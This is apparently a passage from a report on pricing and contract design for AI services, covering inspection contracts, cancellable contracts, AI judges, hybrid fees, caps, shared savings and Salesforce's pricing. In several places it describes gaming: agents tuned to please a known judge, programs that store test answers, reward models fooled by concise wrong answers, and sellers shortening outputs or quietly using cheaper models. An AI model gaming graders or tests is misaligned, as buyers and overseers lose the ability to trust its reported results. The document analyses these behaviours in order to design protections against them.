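A buyer can use a free but rough signal to decide which jobs to put through a costly inspection, instead of choosing them at random. Saig and colleagues call this an adaptive contract. It sets the payment for every combination of results in advance, so the seller knows what each kind of work will earn.

They tested the idea on existing data from three older OpenAI models, which had answered the same 805 prompts. The buyer wanted GPT-4o, but the seller could secretly run GPT-4o mini or GPT-3.5 Turbo at less than a tenth of the cost. The free signal was whether an answer had at least 250 characters. The costly signal, priced at 30 cents, was a person's judgment of whether the answer was better than GPT-4 Turbo's. They assumed that a better answer was worth $2 to the buyer.

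In the best contract, the buyer inspected only short answers and paid 47 cents for each one the judge preferred. The buyer paid 3 cents for each long answer without inspecting it. The buyer gained an average of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the nearest simpler contract, which according to Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen was payment by length alone.

Paying by answer length alone cannot make GPT-4o the most profitable choice. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote short answers most often and GPT-4o mini wrote long ones most often, so paying more for either length would favour a cheaper model. Inspecting every answer would cost 30 cents per answer. The adaptive contract inspected only short answers, which made up 11% of GPT-4o's output, so inspection cost about 3 cents per answer on average.

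The contract assumes that the seller chooses a model but doesn't change how it writes. A seller who knew the terms would earn more by making every answer short. If people still preferred 46% of GPT-4o's short answers, the seller's profit would rise from about 5 cents per answer to 21 cents. The buyer would have to inspect everything, and the buyer's gain would fall from $1.00 to about 40 cents. The 46% might not hold, because the questions that now get short answers may be unlike the rest. Still, length is a poor signal once payment depends on it, because the seller can change it with one line of instructions.

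The 14% is also uncertain. When Saig and colleagues repeatedly resampled the prompts, the adaptive contract beat the simpler ones in about 90% of the samples, usually by 1.5% to 21%. It can't do worse on the data used to design it, because the simpler contracts are among its options.

A second case study used software repairs, with two tests first and eight more if the buyer chose to inspect. When tests were cheap, the best contract gave the extra tests to programs that had passed both of the first two. When tests cost more, it gave them to programs that had failed both, which left far fewer to inspect. The best model passed 65% of the time, so it would pass both tests 42% of the time and fail both only 12% of the time. The calculation assumes that test results are independent, so it doesn't apply to a program that stores the answers to every test it has seen.

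### When the buyer can leave at any time

These contracts assume that both sides know how long the work will last, but many buyers can cancel whenever they like. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this freedom can stop a contract from favouring the better model.

Suppose a buyer pays $60 for the first successful software repair and then leaves. In one dataset, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds on 61% of repairs at $27.03 per attempt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50% at $8.05. Each success therefore costs the seller an average of $44 with Opus and $16 with Sonnet. The seller collects $60 either way, so it makes an average of $28 more with Sonnet. The choice of model may not matter much to a buyer who needs one working repair, since Sonnet takes an average of two attempts and Opus 1.6. It matters more if failures are slow to detect or do damage.

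Another contract pays only if every job succeeds. When the number of jobs is fixed, this is the cheapest way to reward the seller for using the better model, because a perfect record is the strongest evidence that it did. Ten successes in a row are seven times as likely with Opus as with Sonnet. But if the number isn't fixed and the buyer stays until the first failure, the seller never gets paid, so it might as well run the cheapest model.

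Velasevic and colleagues propose a payment that depends on how well the record fits each model. The score starts at 1 and changes after every job:

new score = old score × (chance of that result with the cheaper model ÷ chance with the promised model)

In the Claude example, each success multiplies the score by 0.82 and each failure multiplies it by 1.28. The seller receives a set payment if the score is 1 or less when the buyer leaves, and nothing otherwise. Over ten jobs, the seller needs at least six successes to be paid.

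The payment has to be large when the models are hard to tell apart. If the buyer may leave after one job, it must be at least

extra cost of the better model ÷ difference in success rates = $18.98 ÷ 0.11 = $173

A buyer certain to stay for ten jobs could offer about $675 for all ten, or $67.50 a job, because ten results distinguish the models better than one. A buyer who wants the freedom to leave early would have to pay more per job, and might prefer to let the seller use Sonnet.

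This rule also carries a serious risk for honest sellers. A seller running Opus has a 39% chance of failing the first job, and would receive nothing if the buyer then left. In Velasevic and colleagues' approach, a higher cut-off can protect the seller. If the payment is due unless the score exceeds 20, an honest seller has at most a 5% chance of losing it, no matter when the buyer leaves. The buyer then has to offer more, because a seller using the cheaper model also gets paid more often.

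A buyer who doesn't know the cheaper model's success rate can use a version of the rule that needs only the quality level the seller promised. This version resembles the gambler's score in the audits of token counts. The researchers also designed a contract to favour Claude Sonnet 4.5 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that it discouraged the seller from using any other Claude model on the leaderboard, though such a contract may not deter the seller from using a model that is both worse and more expensive. These findings are calculated from benchmark results on 50 tasks, and no seller has worked under these terms. The buyer would also need enough bargaining power to impose them.

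### Who judges the work

Under all these contracts, someone has to decide whether a job succeeded. In customer service, the seller's own system usually decides. The buyer often knows more about the result, but it has an interest in the verdict because it gets a refund for each job it rejects. An outside inspector is a better choice if its fee doesn't depend on what it finds. Vaudit doesn't meet that condition because it keeps a share of what it recovers.

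Another language model is the cheapest judge, but the evidence on its accuracy is mixed. The AI reviewer in Vaid's 2026 experiments caught nearly every cheat, but those programs had all cheated on one known faulty test. One of the reward models in *One Bias After Another*, also from 2026, did no better than chance when the right solution was concise, so a seller could do as well with a wrong answer as with a right one. Most of the judges in *Judging the Judges* preferred long answers, so a buyer who relied on them would also pay for padding.

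If a model detects 80% of shortcuts and wrongly rejects 10% of honest work, the earlier formula, adjusted for those wrongful rejections, has the buyer use it to judge 13.6% of passed jobs. For an honest seller with 1,000 jobs, of which 880 pass, that means about 120 judgments and 12 wrongful rejections. If a person reviewed each rejection for $5, the appeals would cost $60, or 6 cents per job. If the buyer had the model judge every pass because it was so cheap, it would wrongly reject 88 jobs, and the appeals would cost $440.

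If a seller knows which judge will grade the work, it can also tune its agent to score well with that judge. As with the CoIn audit of hidden reasoning, choosing late helps, so a buyer could keep several judges and pick one only after the seller has delivered the work.

### Results with several causes

Someone who can judge a result perfectly may still not know what caused it. If an AI agent answers shoppers' questions and sales rise in December, the agent may have helped, or the increase may have come from Christmas shopping.

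Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos divide the noise in an outcome into two parts:

noise in the outcome = measurement error + influence of other causes

Better records reduce only the measurement error in sales, not the variation from causes other than the agent. Suppose each has a variance of 4, and so does the buyer's report of the seller's costs. By Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos's rule for combining the two signals, a third of the variable pay should then depend on the outcome. If the buyer could measure sales perfectly, that share would rise to half. It couldn't rise further unless the buyer could separate the agent's effect on sales from everything else. Where that is impossible, they expect contracts to keep paying for both inputs and outcomes even after measurement improves.

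A randomised trial can estimate how many sales the agent adds. The shop could offer the agent to 1,000 shoppers and withhold it from another 1,000. If 60 buy in the first group and 50 in the second, the estimate is about ten added sales, not 60. But chance alone often produces a gap that large between groups of this size. With 100,000 shoppers in each group, a gap of 1,000 sales would be clear evidence that the agent adds sales. Payment for added sales therefore suits large businesses, though even they lose some sales by withholding the agent from some shoppers.

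Sellers' published pricing is consistent with this limit. Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, examined 52 AI product lines from companies on a Forbes list. Only one, Sierra's customer service product, openly charged by outcome, and Sierra didn't publish its rates. Another 23 published no pricing at all, so some of them may charge by outcome in private. A separate group of unusual pricing designs included three outcome-priced products, all for customer service. (Gupta works at Stripe, which sells billing software, and excluded Stripe from the sample.) Bain's *AI Pricing* gives examples of work that suits outcome pricing less well. Companies often dispute which marketing produced a sale, hiring decisions involve many people and systems, and programmers' productivity is hard to measure consistently.

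### A base fee and a bonus

A hybrid contract combines a base fee, payment for inputs and payment for outcomes, or any two of these. In the token model, adding a base fee didn't change how hard the seller worked. But a base fee can make refunds more effective, because the seller has more to lose if it must return the fee as well as the bonus when the buyer finds a shortcut.

The table compares three contracts, each with just enough inspection to remove the gain from the 1,000-token shortcut. Inspection always detects it.

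| Payment | Share inspected | Buyer's gain per job at $0.30 an inspection | Buyer's gain per job at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per success | 9.6% | 85 cents | 46 cents |
| $0.21 per success | 29% | 137 cents | 27 cents |
| $0.50 base fee and $0.21 per success | 8.6% | 92 cents | 59 cents |

When inspection is cheap, the buyer does best with a small bonus and frequent inspections. When inspection costs $5, the base fee is worth paying because it lets the buyer inspect less often. A 50-cent penalty would have the same effect and cost the buyer nothing if the seller were honest, but the buyer would have to collect it. A buyer who holds back the base fee until after the inspection can refuse to pay it.

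Dalmia (2026), in *A Commodity Indexed Pricing Framework for Autonomous AI Agents*, borrows another mixture from long-term contracts for liquefied natural gas:

price = share of model costs + share of the value produced + fixed charge

For example, the buyer might pay 10 cents for model costs, 5% of a $2 success and a fixed 20 cents, for a total of 40 cents. If model prices halved, the total would fall to 35 cents, whereas under a fixed outcome price the seller would keep the saving. The seller gains nothing by using extra tokens if the charge for model costs follows a published index of token prices for a standard amount of work, but can again profit from them if the charge follows the seller's own bill.

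### Caps

A cap limits the bill when the buyer can't predict how much work a job needs. One developer running a hundred agents in parallel ran up $1.3 million in token charges in 30 days, according to TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*.

Buyers of custom software have long used capped hourly contracts. *Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services* (Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss, 2013) examined 270 contracts that a large international bank signed between 2000 and 2003.

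| Contract | Share of contracts | Vendor's average earlier business with the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, no changes allowed | 16% | $0.4 million |
| Fixed price, with a procedure for changes | 51% | $4.6 million |
| Partly fixed, partly hourly | 12% | $5.8 million |
| Hourly, with a cap | 5% | $3.7 million |
| Hourly, without a cap | 16% | $7.1 million |

The bank gave open-ended hourly contracts to the vendors it knew best and used caps and firm prices with less familiar ones. That makes sense if familiar vendors have future business to lose. But only 14 contracts had an hourly cap, and the study does not show whether the caps saved money or hurt quality.

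Partly fixed contracts also suit AI agents. In custom software, the client often pays by the hour while the vendor works out what to build, and then pays a fixed price for programming and testing. The seller of an agent could charge by the token while the agent reads the existing code and draws up a plan, and then quote a fixed price for the rest. Bai and colleagues found that agents predict their token use poorly but may be able to identify the expensive jobs, which would be enough for them to ask the buyer for approval before continuing.

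In *The Retry Tax* (2026), a programming agent allowed one attempt per task finished 59.7% of 500 tasks, at 70 cents per finished task. With up to four attempts, it finished 70.0%, at $1.32 per finished task. Average spending on each task, whether or not it was finished, rose from about 42 to 92 cents, so each additional finished task cost about $4.90. The extra successes cost more because easy tasks tend to succeed first, leaving the hard ones for later attempts. A buyer who values a finished task at $2 should therefore allow fewer than four attempts.

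The contract also has to state what happens when the bill reaches the cap. If the agent stops, the buyer pays the maximum for unfinished work. If the seller must finish at its own expense, the buyer is better protected, but near the cap the seller has the same reason to cut corners as it would under a fixed price.

### Shared savings

A target-cost contract softens that sudden change by dividing every saving and every overrun. Buyer and seller agree on an expected cost and a fee, and the buyer then pays

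payment = actual cost + fee + seller's share × (target cost − actual cost)

Take the earlier job with an expected cost of $100 and a fee of $10, and suppose the two sides split any difference equally.

| Actual cost | Seller's profit, cost plus fixed fee | Seller's profit, shared savings | Seller's profit, fixed price of $110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| $100 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
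| $150 | $10 | −$15 | −$40 |

The seller has some reason to economise but doesn't bear the whole cost of an unexpectedly hard job. It also gains half as much from doing less thorough work as it would under a fixed price. The main weakness is that each extra dollar in the target estimate is worth 50 cents to the seller, so it has a reason to estimate high, as defence contractors do.

A buyer could set the target from a trial batch of, say, 100 similar jobs. Token use may double from one run to the next, but the average over 100 jobs varies much less, so the two sides should base payment on the whole batch. The buyer would still need an accurate token count, and a quality check because an agent can also save money by skipping its reasoning.

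Some sellers take a share of the buyer's savings instead. Zuora gives the example of Vantage, which charges 5% of what it saves customers on Amazon's cloud services. But a customer's bill could also fall because the customer closed one of its own products, and Vantage would have contributed nothing to that part of the saving. The contract therefore has to define what the bill would have been without the service, which is again a problem of attribution.

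### Paying later

Many failures become apparent without an inspection if the buyer waits. A customer whose refund never arrives writes again, and a faulty program crashes. In the $1 example, if at least 9.6% of shortcuts are discovered this way while the fee is still refundable, a refund removes the gain from the shortcut and the buyer needs no inspections.

Suppose the shop from the customer-service example could reclaim the 99 cents whenever a customer came back with the same problem within 30 days, through any channel. If 60 of the 100 customers who gave up did so, the shop would recover $59.40. Holding back 99 cents for 30 days would cost the seller less than a cent at 10% annual interest. The seller would worry more about the shop recording a returning customer's new problem as the old one.

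Delay doesn't help with customers who never come back or with errors that take years to appear, and by then the seller may have gone out of business. In *TokenBank*, Chang (2026) tested a system that compensates customers for failed AI services from money set aside beforehand. It settled every approved claim when the fund was large enough. But someone still has to approve the claims, and the seller can't use the money while it is set aside.

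### Salesforce's changes of unit

Salesforce has tried most of the available pricing units. It has offered agents at $2 per conversation, $0.10 per action or a monthly fee per employee, and since July 2026 it has offered its Help Agent at $2 per resolution. Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors* describes a licence that gives a company unlimited use of Salesforce's agents and some other products for a fixed fee over two or three years.

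The choice of unit can change the bill severalfold. If a customer has 1,000 conversations averaging three actions each, and 650 of those conversations end in a counted resolution, the customer would pay $2,000 by the conversation, $300 by the action or $1,300 by the resolution. These prices don't all apply to the same product, so the comparison shows the effect of the units rather than the best offer.

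Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos interpret Salesforce's subscription, usage and outcome charges as the three parts of a well-designed hybrid contract. But offering all three doesn't necessarily make any one customer's contract mixed. A customer who pays only per action gives Salesforce no bonus for resolving the case, even if another customer pays per resolution. Dalmia sees Salesforce's pricing changes as part of a convergence on her three-part formula, but the unlimited licence doesn't fit that formula.

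The changes look more like a search for something customers will accept. Activant Capital notes that Salesforce told American regulators it had "limited experience with determining optimal pricing". Salesforce's chief revenue officer, Miguel Milano, has said that losing money on some AI deals is acceptable because the heaviest users will be the happiest customers, and the company will have decades to earn the money back. If he is right, Salesforce has a reason not to reduce the quality of the service even under a flat fee. That reason is weaker when a customer can't easily leave, and a licence of two or three years gives the customer time to become dependent.

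### How far to move towards outcomes

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue for tying more of the price to results, because a well-designed outcome payment makes it profitable to use a good model. They don't expect the market to adopt such pricing on its own, because early pricing habits can become industry norms even when better options exist. If a few providers dominate, outcome pricing may be available only to buyers with enough market power to set their own terms.

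Amazon's 2026 guidance suggests paying a recruitment agent one sum for each successful candidate screened and another for each hire. The first payment depends on how "successful" is defined, because an agent can raise the number of successful candidates by applying a looser standard. The number of hires is harder to inflate, but it depends on the interviewers, the salary and the other offers a candidate receives.

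Many buyers are reluctant for more practical reasons. BCG's *Rethinking B2B Software Pricing in the Era of AI* cites a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which 47% of buyers struggled to define measurable outcomes and 36% worried about predicting the cost. Bain says sellers find outcome-based deals slow to negotiate and hard to bill. In a Piper Sandler survey cited by Activant Capital, only 7% of companies preferred outcome-based pricing, while 16% preferred to pay purely by consumption. These answers reflect the contracts buyers have seen so far, so better definitions and independent checks might change them.

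A monthly ceiling would make the bill under outcome pricing more predictable, but it would also change the seller's incentive. If a shop pays 99 cents per resolution up to $600 a month, the seller earns nothing after the 606th resolution. It still has to pay for the tokens used on each further case, so it gains by passing customers to the shop's staff until the next month begins.
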